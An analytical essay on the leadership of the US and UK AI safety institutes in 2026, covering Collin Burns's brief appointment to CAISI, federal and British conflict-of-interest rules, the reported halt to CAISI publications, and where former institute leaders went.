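In April 2026 the US Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI. Within days it replaced him with Chris Fall, a science official from the first Trump administration. Press accounts differ on whether Burns had formally started and why he lost the job.

His credentials suited the work. Before joining OpenAI, he helped write MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects that developers used for years to compare language models. At OpenAI, he was lead author of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a study of how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. His team trained GPT-4 on answers from a much weaker model, including its mistakes, and found that GPT-4 often did better than the weaker model.

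### The competing accounts

The Washington Post, citing unnamed people, reported that Burns started on a Monday and that officials pushed him out that Thursday over his work for Anthropic. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the Post reported that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised where he had worked.

The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, published a different version on Thursday 23 April. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, cited sources who said the department had selected Fall while Burns was still being onboarded. A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. If the Post was describing the same week, Burns started on Monday 20 April, and news of his successor came out the day he left.

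The two versions could both be true. Onboarding includes a new employee's first paperwork and ethics briefings, so Burns could have started on Monday and still been onboarding on Thursday. The Daily Signal corrected its story, which had first said that Burns would leave CAISI, as if he already worked there. In November the Associated Press wrote, in a story on ABC News, that the director was "hired and then fired within days". It gave no source for that sentence, so it may have been following the Post.

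The main disagreement is over why Burns was removed. The Post's sources blamed his connection to Anthropic, while the department praised Fall's "scientific leadership" and did not explain what had changed. Both outlets relied on anonymous sources. Burns's supporters would have wanted the public to hear about the Anthropic connection, and department officials would have preferred to call the removal a change of plan rather than a firing.

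Someone in the department very likely knew about Burns's last job. MeriTalk found it on his LinkedIn profile, which listed him as a member of Anthropic's technical staff since December 2024. If the White House really learned of it only that week, the department had probably chosen him without asking the White House first.

### Anthropic's conflict with the administration

On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic until the end of the week to allow the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. Anthropic refused because it did not want its models used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk, a label that can keep a supplier's products out of defence work. OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon soon afterwards, according to Brookings' *Does the Anthropic Pentagon feud mean the end of responsible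 AI*.

Anthropic sued, and a court put the designation on hold. The government appealed around the start of April. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* noted that the appeal listed the heads of several unrelated agencies as filers, including the treasury and health secretaries, which it called a significant escalation. A few weeks later, another department hired Collin Burns, an Anthropic researcher, to run the government's testing centre.

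By then the government also wanted Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with dangerous hacking skills. The company had given only about 40 organisations access to it, and Axios reported that the National Security Agency was using it. On 17 April, three days before Burns apparently started, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026) reported that the president's chief of staff would discuss the model with Dario Amodei. Axios' *AI+ Government* later described the White House as "inching toward" readmitting the company because its models were too powerful to ignore.

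Burns could have been very useful in that situation because he knew how Anthropic built and tested its models. He would also have been leading the evaluation of a model from a company that had employed him until very recently, while the two sides were still in court.

### American rules on shares and former employers

Section 208 of title 18 of the United States Code makes it a crime for a federal employee to take a substantial part in a government matter that would directly and predictably affect their own financial interests. The law also covers the interests of a spouse, a minor child, or a company with which the employee is negotiating for a job. A deliberate violation is punishable by up to five years in prison. An employee can break the law without acting dishonestly, so a CAISI scientist who owned Anthropic shares could have broken it by writing a fair report on Mythos.

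Federal employees have three main ways to comply: recusing themselves, selling the holding, or getting a waiver from the official who appointed them. An agency that orders a sale normally allows up to 90 days for it. To grant a waiver, the official must first decide in writing that the interest is not large enough to affect the integrity of the employee's work. Holdings of up to $15,000 in a company that is a party to the matter are also exempt, but only if the company's shares are publicly traded. Anthropic and OpenAI were both private in April 2026.

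Selling can trigger a large tax bill, so Congress created a certificate of divestiture, which lets the employee postpone the tax on the gain. The employee must get the certificate from the Office of Government Ethics before selling, then put the proceeds into US government bonds or diversified funds within 60 days. The tax comes due when the employee sells the new investments.

Selling all his financial holdings would not have been enough to free Burns to test Anthropic's models. For one year after leaving a company, a federal employee should generally stay out of matters in which that company is a party if a reasonable person would question their impartiality. The agency can authorise them to take part if the government's need outweighs the doubt about their impartiality. Without that permission, Burns would probably have had to leave decisions about Anthropic to a deputy until the spring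 of 2027.

### A hypothetical researcher with $2 million in shares

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a researcher leaves a private lab for CAISI with $2 million of the lab's shares. The shares were worth $200,000 when she received them, and she has already paid income tax on that amount. She will earn $190,000 a year, close to the 2024 maximum for NIST's top salary band.

She could keep the shares and recuse herself, which would cost her nothing and let her gain if the lab's value rises. But CAISI could not assign her to work on that lab's models, and the restriction may extend to rival labs. If a competitor failed a hacking test and delayed its release, her old lab might win customers and her shares might rise, so ethics lawyers could tell her to avoid that test as well. An engineer might still find enough to do under these restrictions, but a director would have to hand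 over much of the centre's most important work.

With a waiver she could work on everything and keep the shares. CAISI would then have to defend her neutrality whenever her old lab did well in a test. A 10% fall in the lab's value would cost her $200,000, more than a year's salary. An official would find it difficult to certify that such an interest was too small to matter.

If she sold without a certificate, she would owe federal tax on a gain of $1.8 million. At the top rate of 23.8%, including the surcharge on investment income, the tax would be about $428,000, more than two years of her new salary. California would also tax the gain if she still lived there. The certificate would postpone the federal tax, and CAISI would get someone with no financial stake in the results, although the one-year rule on her former employer would still apply.

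A certificate would not make up for growth in the shares after they were sold. In February 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion. By June the company had raised another $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and had filed confidentially to go public, according to The Next Web and Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Allowing for the new money, $2 million of shares at the February price would have been worth about $4.7 million four months later. Someone who sold them in February to join the government would have given up about $2.7 million, minus whatever the replacement funds earned. If the shares had fallen instead, selling early would have helped her.

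She might also struggle to find a buyer. In 2026, Anthropic warned investors that any sale of its stock through certain trading platforms was void. It first named eight firms, then cut the list to four after a backlash. An employee of a company with such restrictions may have to keep her stock, and recuse herself, until the company approves a sale or goes public. Her old lab also couldn't safely cover her losses with a special leaving payment. If it paid her more than $10,000 outside its normal practice, knowing that she was joining the government, she would usually have to stay out of its affairs for two years.

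A claim that Burns gave up Anthropic shares to take the job remains unverified. Certificates of divestiture are public, so one would help settle it, but he would have needed one only if he sold shares at a profit and wanted to postpone the tax. A financial disclosure form may never appear, since people who serve 60 days or fewer in a year generally do not have to file one.

### David Sacks and part-time government service

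Section 208 also covers special government employees, whom an agency expects to work no more than 130 days in any 365. They may keep their outside jobs, which suits experts the government needs only occasionally. They cannot use certificates of divestiture, so if they have to sell assets, they pay tax on any gain at once.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, held this status as President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency while remaining with his investment firm, Craft Ventures. He and the firm sold more than $200 million of cryptocurrency-related investments, about $85 million of which was his own. In 2025 the White House gave him waivers to work on cryptocurrency and AI policy despite the remaining holdings. That November, The New York Times reported that he still had stakes in hundreds of companies with ties to AI. Sacks rejected the article's suggestion that he was using his position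 to benefit himself and his friends.

David Sacks's service ended in March 2026. He had not worked the 130 days consecutively, according to *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026). Spread over the 14 months since Trump's inauguration, the days come to about two a week, which would not be enough to run a testing centre. Sacks then became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, whose members include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Trump has since asked the council for a report on the risks of AI.

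Sacks could keep investments that might have disqualified a researcher partly because officials deciding on waivers consider the size of a holding relative to a person's total wealth. A $2 million stake is a small part of a venture capitalist's fortune but might be most of what a young researcher owns. The rule has some logic, because the researcher has more to lose, but it lets a very rich adviser keep a larger stake in the industry than a scientist can.

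The case for strict separation was stronger for Burns than for Sacks, because Burns would have signed off on tests of particular companies' products, while Sacks advised on policy for the whole industry. However, the argument is less persuasive because the administration did not make it.

### Ian Hogarth and the British rules

Britain relies more on officials declaring their interests and departments managing them than on criminal law. Under the Civil Service Management Code, officials must tell their department about any shares or business interests that they or their close family hold and that they could advance through their position. The department can then tell them whether to sell or keep the holding, or how to manage it. An official who conceals an interest would normally face disciplinary action, although corruption is a crime.

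Ian Hogarth had invested in dozens of AI companies, including Anthropic, before he became chair of the Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023. The government said he had agreed to measures to manage potential conflicts, without specifying which shares he would sell or which decisions he would avoid. The public needed those details to judge whether the measures were adequate, because the Taskforce was about to ask Anthropic for access to its models.

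With a flexible system, the department can let an engineer keep a small holding unrelated to her work and be stricter with a chair or director. But outsiders cannot check how strict the department has been unless it publishes the terms.

The hypothetical researcher could face a similar loss in Britain. If she had lived there for years and the department told her to sell, she would pay capital gains tax at up to 24%, or about $432,000 on her $1.8 million gain. Britain has no equivalent of the American certificate to postpone the tax.

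### Political loyalty or conflict of interest

On one reading, the administration applied a test of political loyalty. Burns's employment history did not change between Monday and Thursday. According to the Post's sources, the administration asked him to resign, whereas a government worried about a conflict of interest would normally have asked him to sell any shares and stay away from Anthropic's models for a year. The administration had also accepted other people from the industry, including Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, who came from Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. Burns differed from them in that his last employer had defied the Pentagon.

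If this reading is right, the removal does damage beyond one appointment, because a director who can lose the job over a former employer's politics has reason to worry about how the White House will receive a test result. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such institutions.

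There is also a reasonable case for keeping Burns out of the director's job. The centre depends on developers' consent, and OpenAI or xAI might hesitate to give an unreleased model to someone who had been working for a competitor a few weeks earlier, even if he was honest. Paul Christiano's links to Anthropic raised similar questions in 2024, but he had left the company's trust, had not been on its staff and did not run the institute.

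Burns's position could have become awkward that summer, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's new models because of their hacking abilities, then lifted them after about two weeks. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, quotes Anthropic's statement that CAISI researchers had tested its safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". If Burns had been director, Anthropic's critics would have asked whether he had helped his old company, even if he had taken no part in the tests. Recusing himself would have left the centre without its director during one of its most important assessments.

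Some Republicans were probably suspicious already. *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (Washington Examiner, 17 April 2026) reported that Jason Matheny, then a Biden adviser, had used a little-known law to hire staff who went on to push for policies that Anthropic supported. Matheny and those staff had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic. The article covered events in 2021 and 2022, well before Burns joined the company, and nothing shows that it influenced the decision about him. But anyone who found it convincing would have been uneasy when an Anthropic researcher took over CAISI three days later.

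The conflict was serious enough to justify not choosing Burns as director in the first place. It does much less to explain why the department chose him and then removed him within a week, because the department could have seen the problem from his CV. Unless the department failed to do basic checks, something other than the ethics rules probably changed its mind, and the dispute with Anthropic is the most obvious candidate. This inference depends heavily on the Post's anonymous sources.

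Better evidence could settle why officials removed Burns. If he had already signed an ethics agreement promising to stay out of Anthropic's affairs, a conflict of interest would be an unconvincing reason, because officials had already dealt with it. If he had refused to sell shares or accept a recusal, the department's decision would look sensible. Emails between the department and the White House might show whether anyone discussed recusal or only the feud with the Pentagon. Journalists can request the department's copies under the Freedom of Information Act, though not the White House Office's own records.

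If the administration appointed someone who had just left OpenAI or Google to the same job, a general concern about recent employees of tested companies could not explain Burns's removal. Rejecting such a candidate would make the conflict-of-interest explanation more plausible. Fall came from MITRE, a research nonprofit, so his selection is consistent with Burns having been removed for that reason or for another.

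### The effect on other recruits

A researcher considering the same move has to resign from her lab first and loses any shares she has not yet earned. On a typical four-year schedule, someone who leaves after 16 months, about as long as Burns spent at Anthropic, gives up two-thirds of her original grant. She may also have to sell the rest. If the government then drops her in the first week, she has borne these costs without doing any of the work, and her old employer may not restore what she lost.

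This should deter candidates from Anthropic most, but people at other labs have reason to worry too. OpenAI was on good terms with the Pentagon in the spring of 2026, but its employees could not be sure that would still be true a year later. Researchers drawn mainly by an institute's mission may accept lower pay and lost shares, yet still refuse a job in which their employment history can suddenly count against them.

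No survey or hiring data shows how many people Burns's removal has put off. The centre has had no permanent director since Fall resigned in July. Good candidates may be staying away, but the vacancy could equally be due to slow vetting, the centre's small budget or White House indecision about what the centre should do. Comparing applications from frontier lab staff before and after April would be more informative, especially if CAISI recorded why candidates withdrew.

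The government could reduce the risk to recruits with little effort by finishing the ethics review, putting any recusals in writing, and getting the White House's approval before asking a candidate to resign from a lab. A candidate whom the White House rejected would then still have a job.

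## Institutes led by government officials: Chris Fall, Arvind Raman and Adam Beaumont

After removing Burns, the Commerce Department put Chris Fall in charge of CAISI. Fall had spent most of his career managing research for the government. He resigned three months later, and Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has filled in since. In Britain, Adam Beaumont left the intelligence agency GCHQ in 2025 to run the UK institute. None of the three seems to have worked at a frontier lab, so the objections to Burns hardly applied to them, but they also had less experience with the models their staff were testing.

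### Chris Fall's three months at CAISI

Fall knew the parts of government that fund research and use it. According to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026), he held several posts at the Office of Naval Research between 2012 and 2018, including acting chief scientist. He then moved to the Energy Department and became director of its Office of Science, a large funder of American physics research. He had also worked on national security at the White House science office. After three years as a vice-president of MITRE, he joined the Commerce Department as an adviser to its deputy secretary, so the department already had a replacement on staff when it dropped Burns.

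That background suited some of CAISI's work. To test whether a model can help someone build a nuclear weapon, the centre needs secrets held by other departments, and people there to write the questions and mark the answers. Fall had worked in the Energy and Defense departments, both members of the testing taskforce that the US institute led from 2024. He would have known whom to ask, and he had very probably held a high security clearance for years, two advantages that a researcher from a San Francisco lab would have lacked.

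He was less able to spot a faulty test than someone who had trained frontier models. He could get that knowledge from his staff, but only if the centre could keep them.

Fall had served in Trump's first administration, which gave him better political standing than Burns but doesn't seem to have given him much say. In June 2026 several senior officials were gaining influence over AI policy, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Bessent and Cairncross had clashed over how the government should respond to AI. Fall was holding technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick discussed access to advanced models at the G7 summit. Cairncross was holding his own technical meetings.

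The department confirmed Fall's resignation on 20 July without giving a reason. An unnamed Commerce official said that his appointment had always been temporary and that Raman had been reviewing candidates for several weeks, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns*. The claim about his appointment is plausible, because the department had needed someone at a few days' notice and had chosen an adviser it already employed. But press reports had called Fall simply the director, whereas Raman is "acting" and Beaumont was "interim". The claim also meant that the department did not have to explain why it had lost a second director in three months. It would be more convincing if the department had made it publicly in April.

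### Arvind Raman and the White House

In July the Commerce Department expected to announce a new director "in the coming weeks". On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the centre still had no permanent leader and that Raman was doing both jobs.

Raman was dean of engineering at Purdue University before he joined the government, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). He had been director of NIST for only three weeks when he also took charge of CAISI. The double role helps the centre because NIST's director can argue for its money directly with the commerce secretary. But Raman also has to run the rest of NIST, which works on everything from atomic clocks to building materials. A team testing a model a few days before its release may need a decision the same afternoon, when he may be busy with other NIST work.

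He also shares control of the centre with the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a 12 October report by The Information, a technology news site. A senior Commerce official told The Information that six months earlier Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to help manage the centre. That would have been around April, when the department replaced Burns with Fall. A White House official said that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross, and blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

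Two former government officials gave the Associated Press a similar account of informal reporting to the White House. All of these sources were anonymous, but some worked for the administration and others had left government, so they probably had different reasons for talking. If they are right, Raman is formally in charge of senior staff who answer to someone else.

If those staff found that an unreleased model could break into a power station's control systems, they would normally tell Raman, who would tell Lutnick. Under the new arrangement they could go straight to Cairncross, who could warn the electricity companies that day. But the White House could also see an awkward result before NIST could publish or defend it. Critics told the Associated Press they feared that officials might alter or mute findings to suit the industry, though the article gave no example of this happening.

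Defenders of the change hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre more money, which it needs. If each researcher costs $250,000 a year in salary and benefits, CAISI's entire $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The Associated Press called the centre "tiny" and mentioned departures but gave no headcount, so it is hard to say how many people it has lost since January 2025. In February 2025, most of its staff were still on probation and the administration was preparing cuts at NIST. Giving up three senior officials would be a serious loss for a centre of that size.

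The White House was also losing technical knowledge. Axios reported in June that Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, and Thomas Lind, Cairncross's head of policy, planned to leave. The people now overseeing the centre may therefore depend heavily on the officials they are borrowing from it.

### Adam Beaumont and the scientists below him

Officials ran the UK institute from its first months. Beaumont replaced the first of them, Oliver Ilott, in about September 2025. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* first reported the appointment the following month, and the institute confirmed it only after Transformer asked. Ilott had become interim director general for AI in the institute's parent department, so Beaumont probably reported to his predecessor.

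Beaumont had worked in government since 2007. His official biography, *Adam Beaumont*, states that he was GCHQ's chief AI officer and led an AI research lab. It also lists crisis leadership during major terrorist incidents and policy advice in London and Washington. His American experience was useful because the UK and the US had just agreed to exchange staff between their institutes. He told Transformer that the institute should "resist false certainty" and build up evidence so that the government could respond proportionately.

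Beaumont lacked frontier lab experience, but his technical colleagues Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, and Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, had it. The US institute under Elizabeth Kelly and the EU AI Office's safety unit also paired an official with scientists. Burns would have been an exception, as a lab researcher leading one of these bodies.

The director and the chief scientist need different skills. If the British red team gets past a model's safeguards a week before release, the chief scientist has to decide whether the attack works reliably and whether an ordinary criminal could repeat it. The director has to decide which ministers and agencies should know, and must answer the developer if it complains to the government. Beaumont could do the director's work without being able to write the attack, and Irving could spend the week improving the test instead of attending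 meetings.

The arrangement can go wrong if the director rewrites a finding to make it easier for ministers to accept. Requiring the chief scientist to approve the wording of every result would be one way to prevent this. The director could still delay a report or keep it secret, but could not change its findings. He could also tell an angry company that he had no power to negotiate the conclusion.

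A director without a technical background is also more vulnerable when the scientists leave. Leung took on a second job as the Prime Minister's adviser in August 2025, just before Beaumont arrived. She and Irving both gave up their full-time posts in 2026. Beaumont's successors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, still have research directors such as Chris Summerfield, but not Leung and Irving, who best combined knowledge of frontier labs with authority inside government.

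Transformer expected Beaumont's appointment to bring the institute closer to the intelligence agencies. That would give its staff better information about who might use AI in attacks and how. It could also make the institute more secretive and draw it away from harms that intelligence agencies rarely study, such as discrimination. The early evidence on secrecy, at least, is reassuring. Beaumont was still interim director in late March 2026, and the institute promptly published its tests of Anthropic's Mythos in April. By contrast, the US testing centre, which was led by a civilian science manager, soon stopped publishing.

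### The reported halt to CAISI's publications

CAISI was still publishing when Fall arrived. On 1 May it released an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. On 2 June President Trump signed his order on testing frontier models, and a week later The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios about reports that CAISI had been directed to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. He only copied in Lutnick, whose department housed the centre.

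The letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) describes a part of the order that has received less attention than its invitation to submit models. The treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency must develop a "classified benchmarking process" for models' hacking skills. They also decide how capable a model must be before the testing scheme covers it. The director of the National Security Agency then decides when it is appropriate to share the assessments with developers and researchers, so a company could submit its model and not learn how it scored.

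These rules explain why some results on hacking would stay secret, but not why CAISI would stop publishing everything else, such as a comparison of how accurately two models answer medical questions. Budd pointed out only that the reported halt came soon after the order. The White House may have given the centre a separate instruction, or officials may have read the order cautiously and applied it to all their work.

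Budd supported a role for the National Security Agency and asked for its experts to work with CAISI's. He wanted the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". Neither Cairncross nor Kratsios appears to have answered him in public. According to the Associated Press, Congress was asking about the missing reports again in August, and CAISI had still not resumed publishing its research in November. The White House did not respond to the AP's specific questions about CAISI.

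A ban on publishing takes away one of the main attractions of a government job for researchers. Scientists build their reputations on published work, so someone who spends two years at CAISI under a ban may have little to show her next employer. She also loses the help of outsiders who could find her mistakes. If her team's software cut off the model's answers too early, a university group repeating the test might notice within days, but if the report were secret, the error could mislead officials for much longer.

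The public loses an independent check on what companies claim. When Anthropic reported CAISI's praise for its safeguards in the summer of 2026, readers could not look up the tests or see whether the centre had also found weaknesses. If only companies can reveal the government's findings, they will tend to publish the flattering ones. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that decisions about AI safety "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye".

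Budd's own argument was mainly about competition. He wrote that CAISI had publicly compared leading Chinese models with American ones in its reports, and had warned businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's. Those reports would have been more persuasive abroad if the centre had been equally open about American models. A foreign bank choosing between an American and a Chinese supplier has little reason to trust the American government if it publishes only the flaws in Chinese models.

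There are good reasons to keep some of this work secret. A working attack on a model's safeguards is useful to criminals until the developer fixes it. A list of test questions about nerve agents could show a terrorist which steps matter. Even a single score can be sensitive, because a foreign intelligence agency that learns which unreleased model is best at hacking knows which one to steal. Publishing test questions also lets developers prepare for them.

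Another reason for secrecy is that companies submit their models voluntarily and may stop if the government publishes embarrassing results. Officials would be tempted to describe this commercial worry as a national security one, because outsiders cannot easily challenge a classified decision.

These arguments mostly justify withholding particular details. If a model solved 30 of 40 hacking challenges, for example, the centre could publish that score after the model's release, keep the challenges secret and let a few cleared outsiders check them. If the centre found that a safeguard had failed, it could delay publishing that result until the developer fixed the safeguard. The British and American institutes did much of this in 2024, when they published their joint evaluations but withheld the UK's biology findings. The administration would have to show that models have since become so dangerous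 that even results like these must stay secret, and it has not tried to do so publicly.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The force had adopted its charter by 15 October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*.

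Under the reported charter described in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the force's vice-chairs are Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Its members include Hegseth, the defence secretary, and Vice President JD Vance. Condoleezza Rice, who was once secretary of state, and David Sacks take part from outside the government.

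The force has 120 days to report to Trump and the White House chief of staff. If the 120 days began when it adopted the charter, the report is due in mid-February 2027. The report must cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. Members will also look at risks to specific industries and services, including banks, farms and the water supply.

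Under its charter, the force is to consider whether the law should require AI labs to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get round safeguards, which would be a large change in American policy. Members will need technical help to work out what companies would have to report. Users try to trick chatbots all the time, so officials would receive too many trivial cases if companies had to report every attempt. Limiting the requirement to successful attempts would still miss those that companies failed to notice. Someone who has run a lab's monitoring system would know where a sensible threshold might lie.

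None of the four leaders has that background. Clayton has an engineering degree from 1988 but made his career in law, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. Ferguson is a lawyer, Michael was Uber's chief business officer, and Kupor was a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They know how to regulate markets and run large organisations, which will matter if the report leads to new rules. But accounts of the charter mention no technical staff, so the force will presumably have to borrow experts from CAISI or other agencies.

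Borrowing from CAISI may be awkward, because Kratsios and Cairncross reportedly manage its senior officials and Hindustan Times doesn't name either of them as a member of the force. Kupor could help in another way, because his office can let agencies hire AI specialists directly, as it did under Biden. He could also use his place on the force to argue for more of these specialists at CAISI.

Clayton's public remarks suggest that he does not want to slow the industry down. Before his appointment, he told CNBC that AI was a national security issue but that pausing its development would be a bad strategy while other countries carried on, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). He now expects ways of governing AI to develop through dialogue, and has pointed to how the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve manage risk.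 Both employ many specialists and can make companies hand over information. CAISI has few specialists and no such power, so dialogue alone would be far from enough for it to follow their example.

Democratic Representative Josh Gottheimer questioned whether the force would produce real protections or be a public relations exercise. Representative Lori Trahan, also a Democrat, complained that it had no lasting strategy authorised by Congress. The same complaint applies to CAISI, which the executive branch created and has renamed twice.

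### Making CAISI permanent

Jay Obernolte, a Republican representative from California, has called for a law to make CAISI a permanent unit of NIST, according to MeriTalk. Currently, a commerce secretary can change the centre's purpose with an announcement, as happened in June 2025. If Congress wrote the centre's duties into law, the administration would need Congress's agreement to remove them or abolish the centre. That would help with recruitment, because a researcher deciding whether to leave a lab could be more confident that a job at CAISI would still exist after the next election.

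Support for the centre is not strictly partisan. Its supporters include Budd and Obernolte, who are both Republicans, and OpenAI, which has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and backing.

Making the centre permanent would not by itself solve many of the problems of 2026. Congress can create an office by law and then give it very little money in the annual budget. A permanent centre could still spend months under an acting director, and its senior staff could answer informally to the White House. To prevent this, the law would have to specify who appoints the director, how long the post may stay vacant and whom the staff report to. It would also have to require the centre to publish its results by default, and officials to give Congress a written reason each time they withhold a result.

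## Where institute staff go afterwards and the rules on taking industry jobs

Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, joined Anthropic about a month after she left government. Under her, the institute had signed a testing agreement with Anthropic and examined one of its models before release. American law allowed her to take the job because it mostly restricts how former officials deal with the government. British rules can delay such a move or attach conditions to it, but they carry no criminal penalties.

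### Where the leaders went

The table covers leaders of the two institutes who have left the posts that made them prominent, and Nitarshan Rajkumar, who co-founded the British institute. It leaves out people still in their posts, such as Chris Summerfield and Arvind Raman.

| Name | Came from | Institute post | Went to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | Cambridge (PhD student) | UK co-founder and policy adviser, until August 2024 | Oxford fellowship and Cambridge PhD |
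| David Krueger | Cambridge | UK research planning, 2023 to early 2024 | Academia |
| Rumman Chowdhury | Humane Intelligence (non-profit) | UK research director, late 2023 | Unknown |
| Yarin Gal | Oxford | UK research director, from 2023 | Oxford, where he had kept his post |
| Ollie Ilott | Downing Street | UK director, 2023 to about September 2025 | Parent department, as interim director general for AI |
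| Geoffrey Irving | Google DeepMind | UK research director, then chief scientist, April 2024 to mid-2026 | Resolution (non-profit) |
| Jade Leung | OpenAI | UK chief technology officer, until September 2026 | Vice-chair of the institute |
| Adam Beaumont | GCHQ | UK interim director, about September 2025 to 2026 | Unknown |
| Elizabeth Kelly | White House | US director, February 2024 to February 2025 | Anthropic |
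| Elham Tabassi | NIST | US chief technology officer, February 2024 to early 2025 | Brookings Institution (think tank) |
| Paul Christiano | Alignment Research Center | US head of AI safety from April 2024, later senior technical adviser | OpenAI Foundation board, while still an adviser |
| Adam Russell | University of Southern California | US chief vision officer, from April 2024 | University of Southern California, then "TIP" |
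| Rob Reich | Stanford | US senior adviser, from April 2024 | Unknown |
| Mara Quintero Campbell | Commerce Department | US acting chief operating officer, from April 2024 | Unknown |
| Mark Latonero | White House | US head of international engagement, from April 2024 | Unknown |
| Collin Burns | Anthropic | US director, for a few days in April 2026 | Unknown |
| Chris Fall | Commerce Department | US director, April to July 2026 | Unknown |

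Of these 17 people, only Kelly is known to have taken a job at a frontier lab, though Christiano joined the board of the foundation that controls one. Four went to universities, two to non-profits and two to other public posts. The remaining seven have no confirmed destination, but Reich was on leave from Stanford and probably went back.

Most of what is known about where staff went comes from the staff themselves or their new employers. Irving announced his non-profit in his leaving essay, and Brookings (2025) announced Tabassi's appointment as head of its AI programme. *Adam Russell*, a biography published by his institute at the University of Southern California (ISI), says he served in the Commerce Department under the law that lets universities lend staff to the government. He seems to have returned to the university before joining "TIP", which is probably the National Science Foundation's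 technology directorate.

Some of the evidence is old. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* reported Rajkumar's departure. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Nitarshan Rajkumar* listed his Oxford fellowship and his work on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but that biography dates from April 2025 at the latest, so he may have moved since. NIST's *Mark Latonero*, a staff page, still gave his old title in November 2025, five months after the Commerce Department renamed the institute. NIST's *Mara Quintero Campbell* was also out of date in July 2025.

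The table covers only leaders, who are not a representative sample of staff. Many of them were officials or professors, whereas frontier labs mostly want engineers and researchers. Less prominent people also leave without a press release. Christina Knight, a senior policy adviser at the US institute, went to Scale AI to work on red teaming and safety evaluations, according to Stanford Law School's *Christina Q. Knight*. Scale AI is part of the industry but is not a frontier lab.

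The seven unknown destinations also matter in such a small group. If all seven people had joined frontier labs, the number of leaders who did so would rise from one to eight. A better count may be possible after April 2027, when the UK institute's temporary appointments start to expire and some of its engineers look for new jobs.

### Elizabeth Kelly's move to Anthropic

Kelly's last day at the institute was 5 February 2025, according to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal (2025). The Daily Beast reported that she joined Anthropic in March as head of beneficial deployments, and it is the only source for the month. It counted her among several former Biden officials at the company, but called her a White House aide without mentioning her year at the institute. Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly*, a conference biography, confirms her jobs at the institute and Anthropic.

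Kelly's new work at Anthropic had little to do with testing. In a December opinion piece, Kelly (2025) wrote about bringing AI to organisations that serve vulnerable people, and argued that the lessons on privacy and trust would be useful elsewhere. As director she had been responsible for a team that knew how to break the models of Anthropic's rivals, though she was not an engineer with that skill herself, and she may have seen OpenAI's unpublished results as well as Anthropic's.

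Nothing in the public record shows that she favoured Anthropic. The institute signed the same kind of agreement with Anthropic and OpenAI on the same day. In its report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, published eleven weeks before she left, the institute said that most of the publicly known jailbreaks it tried had worked. A director trying to please a future employer would have had good reason to soften that finding. She also had another reason to look for work that winter, because a new president had just taken office and revoked the executive order she had helped write.

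The date she and Anthropic began discussing a job would be more useful evidence, but neither has published it. If the talks began in February, after her last day, section 208's rule on job negotiations would not have applied. If they began in November, the rule would have required her to recuse herself from decisions affecting Anthropic, including any about publishing that month's report.

### Paul Christiano's two roles

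Christiano's case is stranger because he joined a lab's governing body without leaving government. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI's commercial company and owns a significant stake in it, appointed him to its board. He also joined the committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he had joined the company's board too, but the foundation says he is only a non-voting observer there.

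The foundation describes him as a current senior technical adviser to CAISI and promises that he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from "all model evaluations". The second recusal makes sense because a bad result for Anthropic or Google could help OpenAI.

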